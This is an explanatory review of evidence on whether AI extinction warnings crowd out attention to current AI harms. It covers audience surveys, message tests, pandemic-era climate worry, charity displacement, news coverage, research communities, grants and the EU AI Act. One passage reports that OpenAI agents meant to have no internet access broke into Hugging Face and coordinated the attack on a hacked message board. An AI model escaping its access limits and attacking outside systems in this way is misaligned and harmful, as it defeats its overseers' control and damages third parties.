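A longer exposure might have a larger effect than five headlines. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, and the talk was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

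About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 did not change it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

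The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice within a couple of hours. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just listened to Soares may also have felt pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The audience was also unusual, since its median estimate before the talk was already about 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

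The survey's main weakness as a test of the distraction hypothesis is that it had no question about current harms. It asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which makes extinction risk from AI a priority "alongside" other dangers. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. But because of the word "alongside", people could agree without giving up another priority. If Kestin and Soares had also asked how important it was to stop biased hiring software, the survey could at least have shown whether that rating fell.

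### Making people choose

A direct test would give each participant, say, $10 to divide among three charities: one that helps people harmed by faulty AI decisions, one that funds research on catastrophic AI risk, and one that buys malaria nets. Half of the participants would first read an extinction warning. If they gave more to catastrophic risk research than the other half did, the experimenter could see whether the extra money came from the charity for people harmed by AI or from the malaria charity. None of the experiments described here did this, but several made people choose in other ways.

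People can rank risks differently when they choose among them than when they rate each one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated the severity of AI risks in their own fields and then picked, from a list of 24, the three that concerned them most for the years to 2030. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but eighth by number of picks. Part of the gap may arise because the experts rated only risks they knew well but chose from the whole list. The picks were widely spread, and even the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8% of the experts' top threes. Random picking would have put each risk in 12.5% of them.

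The most detailed forced-choice study of the general public comes from the Seismic Foundation, the consultancy Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four randomly chosen messages at a time and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message three or four times on average.

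Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people were not rejecting every message about mass death.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the failure of the extinction messages: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond less to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test did not examine any of these explanations. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which made nuclear war a more prominent public issue by showing its aftermath. They argue that the danger was not abstract to people in 1983,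 because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

In this kind of test, a message can gain only when another loses. The test measures which message people prefer when they see several together, so it cannot show whether reading about extinction makes someone care less about jobs later. The question was about motivating action, but participants only had to click on a message.

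*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who wants AI safety campaigners to stop leading with extinction, describes a British trial from March 2026. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran the preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 adults and measured how willing they were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people who acted. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

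In both the trial and the American message test, extinction motivated people least. The two can't be compared on what motivated people most, because the American test had no environmental messages. Job losses had a middling score, although surveys often find that jobs are among people's first worries about AI. A harm can worry many people without moving them to do much about it, so the beliefs that Hoes and Gilardi measured are an uncertain guide to political support.

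People who defend the warnings could find the low scores for extinction reassuring, because a message that moves so few people is unlikely to draw many supporters away from campaigns about current harms. Critics could reply that this is the worst case for them, because an extinction story might fill the front page without making readers want to act. Both could be right, since campaigns about current harms could keep their supporters and still lose media coverage.

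Some people do see priorities as competing, but not necessarily as a competition between two kinds of AI harm. In earlier polling by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons for disagreement. The most common reason, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities were more important, and climate change came up especially often.

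Trippenbach and colleagues still want to address severe risks. They want campaigners to build support by focusing on jobs and children, and they expect the resulting pressure to produce laws that also reduce severe risks. If that worked, concern about current harms would help AI safety. But signing a petition against chatbot companions for children does not commit a parent to supporting limits on training the most powerful models. The British post calls the overlap between the two kinds of regulation the "least proven" part of its argument.

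A campaign could also put both kinds of harm into one message. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to record their reactions as they listen, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence appealed to every group. It began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. These were focus groups with no control condition, so they cannot show whether the ending added support.

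## Evidence from COVID-19 and disasters on worry, attention and giving

In early 2020 COVID-19 gave whole populations a new danger to worry about, at a time unrelated to how they felt about older dangers. Researchers who had recently asked people about climate change could ask again to see whether worry about the virus had displaced worry about the climate. But this natural experiment had no unaffected comparison group, because the pandemic reached everyone at once, and researchers could not easily separate its effects from those of other events that year.

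The researchers were testing two hypotheses. In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed the finite pool of worry, the idea that people have limited emotional resources for dealing with threats. The finite pool of attention is the same idea applied to attention. One could be true without the other. For example, someone might stop reading about melting glaciers during a lockdown but still find them as alarming as before.

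Some earlier evidence supported Weber. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) recount in *Beyond the finite pool of worry* that concern about climate change seemed to fall in Britain and the United States after the 2008 recession. After Japan's earthquake and nuclear accident in 2011, people there became more anxious about some hazards and less about others.

### Worry about climate change during the pandemic

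*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports on surveys of the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, which asked how serious it was for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, a very small drop of about 0.09 standard deviations. People also became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

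Survey respondents then had to choose which was the bigger threat to the future of the UK, and 43% chose COVID-19 while 42% chose climate change. For the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19. The word "future" probably favoured climate change because it is the slower danger.

These questions were about seriousness and truth, and a person can think a problem is serious without feeling anxious about it. The 14 months between the surveys also included youth climate strikes, wildfires in Australia and a British commitment to net-zero emissions by 2050, which might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because having heard about the strikes or the wildfires was not significantly correlated with a change in how serious people thought the problem was.

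*Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry' for climate change?* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) compared 7,998 people's answers to the question "How worried are you about climate change?" in a Norwegian panel survey in January 2020, before the virus reached Norway, and in January 2021. Worry fell slightly. In the full samples, which include people who answered only once, the average went from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. People born in 1980 or later showed no significant change, although they were about as worried about the virus as most older people.

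Among 2,065 members of the panel, Gregersen and colleagues found no correlation between how much people feared infection and how much their worry about climate change fell. People who worried more about infection also worried slightly more about climate change. However, this was a fairly weak test of whether fear of the virus reduces climate worry, because Norwegians were not very afraid of catching the virus themselves.

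In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested both hypotheses in the United States, Italy and China. They report that as attention to and worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. This is evidence against the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis of Weber, who coauthored the paper.

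*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), a conference poster on the same project, describes data from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, including about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. The poster summarizes this as "worry begets worry", but low mood might have led people to report more worry about both.

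People can still worry about other threats during a war. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. About 52% said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49% of the sample were rather or very worried about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change within three years. The analysis had no pre-invasion survey for comparison, so worry about the climate may still have fallen.

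### Why the Twitter studies seem to disagree

Attention fell much further than worry. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Until 23 March 2020, links about climate change made up 0.25% of the total on a typical day. From then until early August they made up 0.05%, a fall of 80%. The number of climate links also fell, so their smaller share was not just the result of people sharing more pandemic news. Sharing of climate links recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires.

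Evensen and colleagues saw something similar in the UK, where the share of tweets with a known location that contained the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. They found that beliefs there stayed stable over the same period.

Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, went further and argued that worry itself had fallen. They studied nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021 (university announcement, *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*, 2022). As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. This happened even though Twitter had more daily users in 2020 and 2021 and there were more Atlantic hurricanes and larger American wildfires. A later study of nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions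 in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), controlled for news coverage, natural disasters and the 2020 American election. It found the same pattern, strongest in 2020 and weaker in each of the next two years.

People can worry about something without posting about it, so the number of tweets can fall while worry stays steady. The fall in fear in those tweets is harder to explain, but it may mean that the mix of people tweeting changed. Suppose that in February ten people tweet about the climate: five who are frightened and five who work in energy policy. By April, four of the frightened people are tweeting about the virus instead. Only one in six of the people still tweeting about the climate is frightened, down from half, but none of the original ten has become less worried, so a panel survey of all ten would find no change.

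The surveys could also have missed a fall in worry. Spisak and colleagues point out that people may tell a pollster they are concerned about the climate because it sounds good. Panel surveys taken a year apart would miss a two-week dip in worry, which daily tweets might show. Still, the surveys measure worry more directly than a count of frightened words does, and they suggest that any lasting fall was small.

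Support for action may be easier to displace than worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression made Europeans less supportive of climate policies than a message about the climate alone did. But they also cite a German experiment in which the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action.

### Disaster appeals and other charities

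The distraction hypothesis has a counterpart in charity, that a big appeal for one cause takes money from the rest. Deryugina and Marx (2020) tested it in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* with American tax records and the 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person between 2002 and 2017. They looked at households in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, because the tornado was unlikely to have harmed them directly. Each additional death raised those households' total giving to all causes by $2.21 million. The standard error was $1.09 million, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about $4.3 million.

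A rise in total giving rules out complete displacement but not partial displacement. If donors gave an extra $3 million to tornado victims and $1 million less to other causes, the total would still rise by $2 million. Deryugina and Marx therefore examined charities located near the donors and found no significant loss. In an earlier version of the paper, they could reject displacement of more than 16 cents of each extra dollar. They could not test for losses at charities in other states. Their tax data also cover only the roughly 30% of households that itemise their deductions, though those households make about 84% of individual donations.

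In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017) used daily records of donations by 107,559 British donors from June 2009 to July 2014. During that time the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money for 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals. Over the 20 weeks after an appeal, donations to the committee and its members were about 71% higher than usual. Donations to all other charities were essentially unchanged, and total giving rose by almost 7%. If the extra money had all come from other charities, donations to them would have fallen by about 4.5%, and the data rule out a fall that large.

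The average includes some losses. Other charities received 10% more than usual in the first five weeks but less than usual later, which cancelled the gain. Health charities ended the 20 weeks 5% down. Scharf and colleagues also argue that causes compete in donors' minds even when total donations to other charities do not fall. In their model, people give partly for the "warm glow" of giving, and the model can explain the pattern of donations only if the glow from one cause can partly replace the glow from another. On this account, the other charities avoided an overall loss because the appeals brought in so much new money.

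In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022), Sarah Smith suggested that disaster appeals remind people to give to other charities. The 2017 paper had rejected that explanation because donors who never gave to the appeals did not increase their other giving. Publicity alone did not seem to help unrelated charities.

Some evidence also suggests that giving to one cause displaces giving to another. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% and political donations fell by 18.8%. Six weeks may be too short to show whether the political donations were lost or only postponed. But Deryugina and Marx note that in many laboratory experiments, an opportunity to give to one charity also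 reduces giving to others.

### From a virus and the climate to two dangers of AI

The results on worry fit the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about current harms. They also suggest that a threat lasting for months might not do so either. But climate change was a familiar worry by 2020, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that since the recession it may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Most people have worried about deepfakes and chatbots for only a few years, so that concern may be easier to displace, as concern about the climate seems to have been in 2008.

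The fall in attention is a reason to take the distraction hypothesis seriously, but the 80% figure should not be applied to AI, because a warning about extinction is a much smaller shock than the pandemic. Between March and August 2020, tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5% of UK tweets with a known location, roughly ten times the share that "climate" had before the pandemic. The pandemic also closed schools and workplaces.

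Two dangers from the same technology may also be more closely linked in people's minds than a virus and the climate, although Bostrom and colleagues (2020), in *Credible Threat*, found that people saw even those two as similar in many ways. Links other than similarity might matter too. In the poster by Sisco and colleagues, more attention to COVID-19 on Twitter and in the news went with less attention to climate change and terrorism but more to the economy and unemployment, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work. If people think that the same careless companies are responsible for biased software and for the risk of extinction, a story about extinction may bring attention to the bias too.

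A close link between two dangers could also do harm, because disbelief could spread between them as easily as worry. Someone who decides that warnings about AI causing extinction were exaggerated may become more sceptical of reports about biased software, whereas a false alarm about a virus would give them little reason to doubt climate science. The COVID-19 studies cannot show which effect is stronger.

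The studies of giving are the hardest to apply. Donors can see victims of tornadoes, famines and current AI harms on television, but not victims of human extinction. The studies also cover individual donors, who can decide to give more this year, rather than foundations that have already fixed their AI budgets. The result on political donations may be more relevant than it looks, because both camps want new laws. A donor who responds to an extinction warning by supporting a research institute might then give less to a candidate who has promised to regulate hiring software.

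## Media coverage, research papers and funding since 2023

News stories, research papers and grants are more direct evidence of how people divide their attention between two dangers of AI than studies of tornadoes and viruses are. If the extinction warnings of spring 2023 took resources from work on current harms, the number of stories, papers or grants about those harms should have fallen since then, or grown more slowly than it would have without the warnings.

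### Searches and followers in 2023

The earliest evidence was Google search data. In the months after the first big warnings, searches for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation higher than between the launch of ChatGPT and those warnings, and searches for "AI ethics" were a full standard deviation higher. Of 14 search topics connected with current harms, including critics such as Emily Bender and groups such as the AI Now Institute, 11 rose and three fell.

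Interest in AI was growing anyway, so a rise in searches related to current harms does not show that warnings about existential risk did no damage. A simple causal model is meant to remove that general growth by holding overall interest in AI constant. In this model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk went with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. The other ten estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

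Searches for "AI ethics" rose a lot, but the model implies they would have risen slightly more without the talk of extinction. That estimate assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, and a Senate hearing that covered both extinction and bias would violate that assumption. The copyright result is weak evidence because most people who look up copyright are probably not thinking about AI.

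On Twitter, prominent critics of the AI industry gained followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before. Bender and Meredith Whittaker both had sudden jumps. But some of the new followers may have come to watch them argue about extinction, which does not help underpaid data workers. All of this evidence was inconclusive and came from the first year of the dispute.

### News coverage up to the middle of 2026

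Newspapers have since given far more space to AI's dangers. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for those with at least one term about AI and at least one about risk. Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the steepest growth after 2022. In the earlier model, this is growth in T, the total attention to AI's dangers, drawn from subjects other than AI. The search probably exaggerates this coverage, since it counts articles that mention a danger only in passing.

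Shen then used software to sort the articles into recurring topics and matched them to seven categories of AI risk. Only four categories had topics of their own in this newspaper: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Discrimination, the best-known harm the critics raise, had none, and neither did the safety and failures of AI systems, the safety side's main worry. The labels are rough, however. The peaks in "misinformation" came mostly from stories about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary safety commitments.

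Extinction also appears to be a minor subject in samples broader than the *Journal*, a business paper. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news from 27 countries, none of them in Latin America, found that societal risks received the most coverage, followed by legal, cognitive and content-safety risks. Existential risk came fifth of six, ahead of environmental risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news with the research literature and found that journalists emphasized tangible harms more. Misinformation, for example, ranked seventh among the risks in the research documents but was more prominent in the news.

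These rankings contradict the stronger versions of the distraction hypothesis, in which extinction dominates the news, but they don't rule out a smaller loss of coverage for current harms. Even if stories about extinction made up only 5% of coverage, they could all have replaced reports on wrongful arrests. A ranking also gives a front-page story and a paragraph on page 20 the same weight.

Reports of actual harm have also increased. The number of reports in the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports about AI mishaps, rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed that of 2024 by October (Booth, 2026, in TIME). News outlets were evidently still covering such stories, but people were also using AI much more, so there were probably more mishaps to report. If mishaps doubled while reports rose by only half, the average mishap would get a quarter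 less coverage than before.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts incident reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes' share of coverage grew, some rose and fell, and others declined, so current harms also compete with one another for attention. Because total coverage was growing, a theme's share could decline without its number of stories falling.

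The best count of media coverage for the first half of 2026 comes from CARMA, a company that measures coverage for corporate clients. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. In 2025, the leading risk in coverage was AI systems operating beyond meaningful human oversight. By the first half of 2026, cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance had overtaken it. The share of AI coverage with a negative tone rose from 13% to 28% over the same period. If coverage of loss of control had been crowding out coverage of present dangers, that effect was weakening as the press became more critical of AI.

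Sanchis also broke down the objections to AI in the articles. Job losses made up 13% of them, monopoly power 9%, military use 8% and bias only 3%. The largest category, at 32%, was "ethical concerns", which is too vague to assign to either side. Campaigners against discriminatory software could fairly complain about the 3%, but on these figures they have lost attention mainly to stories about jobs, monopolies and war.

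### The break-in and the resignation

Sanchis's data end in June 2026, just before the events that revived the dispute. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to have no internet access broke into Hugging Face and used a message board they had hacked to coordinate the attack, according to the Polish news report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* from RMF24. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that joined the attack.

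Some critics of the extinction warnings say that this break-in got a tiny fraction of the coverage that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic received in September. That may be because hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas Coxon was a young insider who said that his colleagues' work might kill everyone. If the critics are right, the difference fits Hilgartner and Bosk's remark that problems need drama to stay in view, since Coxon's forecast was more dramatic than an actual break-in.

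The available numbers do not test the claim, because they compare Coxon's warning with other warnings rather than with the break-in. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about one million in 48 hours. Post views do not measure press coverage, and the break-in had no single post to compare with Coxon's. A fair test would count articles about each event in the same newspapers over the same number of days.

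Even if far more articles covered the resignation than the break-in, that would not show that one distracted from the other. The break-in happened about two months earlier, so the resignation cannot have reduced coverage of it in July and August. It could only have displaced follow-up stories in September, and it may instead have drawn more attention to the break-in. RMF24 described the break-in in its report on the resignation, because Coxon had mentioned such incidents as a reason to hope for stricter regulation. Polish readers who had missed the news in July could therefore learn about it from a story about extinction. The Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) also ran on SecurityWeek, a trade site that mostly covers present dangers such as ransomware and data breaches, but an additional article on a website need not displace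 another.

Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's reach to anger about data centres, which had prepared the public. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Polls and other tracking found that opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. By September, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates, and other polls found that at least 71% opposed a data centre in their area. If Lichtenberg is right, a present grievance helped a warning about extinction spread, which would make the two causes complements. Critics are concerned with the reverse effect, how extinction warnings affect present grievances.

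The explanation fits the order of events, but so do others. Two more Anthropic safety researchers joined Evan Hubinger in publicly supporting Coxon, and the July break-in had made his warning more believable. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had also signed an open letter that month asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg also considers an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can begin by chance, such as when a few popular accounts share a post early, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. So 100 million views may be weak evidence of what the public had been ready to hear.

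### High concern and low salience

Those views might suggest that AI had become a major political issue, as might polls on concern, such as the one on AI's threat to humanity quoted by The Nation. Concern about present harms is widespread too. Sanchis also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries and found that cybercrime, misinformation and job losses were major reasons for distrusting AI.

Polls on salience give very different results. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about half of one percent name AI or the advance of technology, which is about five people in a poll of 1,000. Some of them may be thinking of extinction and others of a nearby data centre, but five people are far too few to show whether one worry has replaced the other.

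This matters for the distraction hypothesis because current harms were never among the public's priorities, so extinction warnings cannot displace them. Both causes could gain much more of voters' attention from subjects such as the cost of living than from each other. This matters less for journalists, officials and foundation staff, who may work on AI full-time and have to decide which of its dangers to address first.

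### Two research communities of similar size

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those that matched a keyword but were about neither subject. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

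Over the six years, the two fields were almost equal in size. These totals don't show whether safety was growing at the expense of ethics towards the end, and the last year is incomplete because the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences that supplied more than a fifth of the papers, were not yet available. But the two fields together made up only 6.3% of everything the twelve conferences published. Both could have doubled and still made up less than 13%, so neither needed to shrink for the other to grow.

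Roytburg and Miller's "safety" category covers more than extinction risk. Its keywords include "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and "explainability". Their instructions to the language model used a method for making language models less likely to generate harmful content as an example of a safety paper. That method would help someone whom a chatbot insults today. The ethics keywords include "AI governance" and "AI regulation", which also matter to people who fear extinction.

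Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that the two communities rarely write papers together. In their network, 83.1% of co-author pairs were in the same camp. If the camps were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, about half would be in the same camp.

The 83.1% figure should be read with care because the calculation probably left out people who work in both fields or assigned each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. If there were 1,000 links between safety researchers, the first percentage would imply about 361 links between the two fields, and the second would then imply about 773 links within ethics. Links within a field would make up 1,773 of the total of 2,134, which is 83.1%. The three percentages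 therefore fit together exactly if every link counted is within safety, within ethics or between the two, which leaves no place for links to people who belong to both fields.

Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% count as mixed, meaning their work touches on both safety and ethics. The definition is broad. It includes an author with nine safety papers and one on fairness, as well as anyone whose abstract contains a keyword from each list. Still, this much overlap makes it hard to describe the field as two closed camps.

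Roytburg and Miller also claim in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but in their detailed results the figure concerns authors. The shortest chain of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher passes through the best-connected 5% of authors in 88.1% of cases. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in machine learning have a great many co-authors, and it would exist even if there were no divide between the fields.

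They found a similar pattern when they counted how many pairs of authors can be connected in five steps or fewer, where each step goes from one author to a co-author. Of the pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% could be connected this way, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics could be. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from the safety community, perhaps because their field draws on several disciplines that rarely work together.

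Even a complete separation between the two fields would not be evidence that they compete. Heart specialists and cancer specialists seldom write papers together, yet both fields can grow for decades. Even two people who write every paper together may be rivals for the same professorship. Detecting competition would require tracking students, posts and budgets, and checking whether a university that hires a safety researcher then hires one fewer person to work on fairness.

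Separation also makes it harder for the two communities to help each other. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the tools safety researchers develop for examining the inner workings of models could help ethics researchers audit those models for bias. They also propose joint tests, in which a model would have to both resist jailbreaking and treat different groups fairly. If the two communities never meet, each may work for years on a problem that the other has partly solved. This concern is separate from the complaint that one community takes the other's resources.

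### Grants for current harms and for safety

If the warnings had changed funders' priorities quickly, organisations that work on current harms would probably have struggled to raise money in 2023. The table shows grants that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main funders of such work, made to three of these organisations in 2021 and 2023.

| Funder | Recipient | Awarded in 2021 | Awarded in 2023 |
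|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years |
| Ford | DAIR Institute | $1.00 million over 3 years | $1.10 million over 2 years |
| Ford | AI for the People | $0.30 million | none listed |
| MacArthur | Algorithmic Justice League | none listed | $0.50 million over 2 years |
| MacArthur | DAIR Institute | $1.00 million over 2 years | none listed |
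| MacArthur | AI for the People | $0.20 million over 2 years | $0.35 million over 2 years |

Support for the three organisations totalled $3.07 million for 2021 and $3.28 million for 2023, so it changed little overall. Ford's annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League nearly quadrupled, from about $0.11 million to $0.44 million. Ford made its 2023 grants in August, after the main warnings. MacArthur may have decided on its grants before the warnings, since foundations often take months to approve a grant. Because of that delay, any change in the foundations' priorities in 2023 might not have affected their grants until 2024 or later.

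Larger sums followed on 1 November 2023, when ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without specifying a timetable. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched a coalition called Humanity AI, with $500 million to spend over five years. Its aims extend to education and culture, so only part of the money will reach groups like those in the table. Still, foundations made their biggest promises about AI's effects on people today after the extinction warnings had become famous. They might have promised more without the warnings, or the general alarm about AI might have helped persuade them to act.

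The best-known AI safety funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. AlgorithmWatch's position paper cites $336 million for the funder's alignment research. That figure is a running total of past grants, whereas the coalition's $500 million is pledged for future ones. The two figures therefore can't show which side gets more in a given year, but they do show that neither cause relies on money left over from the other, at least among philanthropists.

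None of the funders named here appears on both sides of the comparison, which makes it less likely that a donor would move a grant from fairness work to research on extinction risk. The two fields could still compete for new donors. Someone who got rich from AI shares and wanted to make the technology less harmful might hear only about extinction risk and never consider a group that helps wrongly arrested people.

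The two causes could also compete inside AI companies, where a single manager may decide how many engineers work on biased outputs and how many on loss of control. These companies are among the most likely places for the two causes to share a budget, but foundations' grant records don't cover such decisions.

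## What lawmakers did when both kinds of harm were on the table

Legislatures leave public records of their choices, while companies seldom publish how they divide their engineers between work on biased outputs and work on loss of control. If extinction warnings displace work on current harms, bills against bias or deepfakes should fail, stall or be narrowed when lawmakers take up severe risks. If the two causes help each other, efforts on one should bring votes, allies or enforcement powers to bills on the other.

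### The European Union: rules for models arrive before rules for uses

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act borrowed the structure of product-safety law. The rules for a system depended on its use, so software that ranked job applicants was "high-risk" and a spam filter was not. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they can do both jobs. In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act published a reply. They rejected the letter's more alarmist statements but promised rules designed for very powerful models.

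The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both uses and models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Lawmakers had begun discussing general-purpose AI before the pause letter, so the warnings may only have sped up an addition that ChatGPT had already made likely. Either way, the Act kept its rules on hiring and credit.

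The code of practice, which explains how providers can meet their duties, is closer to a case of displacement. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version, in July 2025, left it off the list of four risks that providers of the most powerful models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers still have to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

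In 2026 the timetables diverged as well. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties for AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure from August 2026 to December 2027, so someone unfairly rejected by hiring software must wait 16 more months for these protections. The duties for high-risk AI built into products now start in August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. But the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026 as planned, so the rules on the most powerful models are already enforceable.

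The official reasons for this had nothing to do with severe risk, even though it looks like what the critics predicted. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance harder than expected. The European Commission had presented its proposal as part of a campaign to make Europe more competitive and lighten regulatory burdens. The rules for general-purpose models could start on time because the code of practice had been ready for a year. Experts convened by the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, wrote that code, while separate standards bodies were responsible for the late standards, so work on one need not have delayed the other.

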